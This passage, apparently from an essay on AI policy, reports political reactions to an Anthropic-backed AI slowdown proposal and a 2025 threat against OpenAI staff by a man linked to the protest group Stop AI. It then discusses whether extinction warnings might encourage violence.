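David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their plan was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, Trump later called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy", then signed the accord about two weeks after that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure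 was dangerous, and for that reason didn't want Amodei, who was winning the race, to decide how fast it should go.

There has been at least one alarming threat. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI had reportedly expressed interest in harming them. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. One case can't show that warnings cause violence, and people have also threatened companies over many things that nobody called an extinction risk. But someone convinced that a few hundred engineers are about to kill everyone he loves may decide that violence is justified, so people who give these warnings have good reason to keep condemning it, as most of them do.
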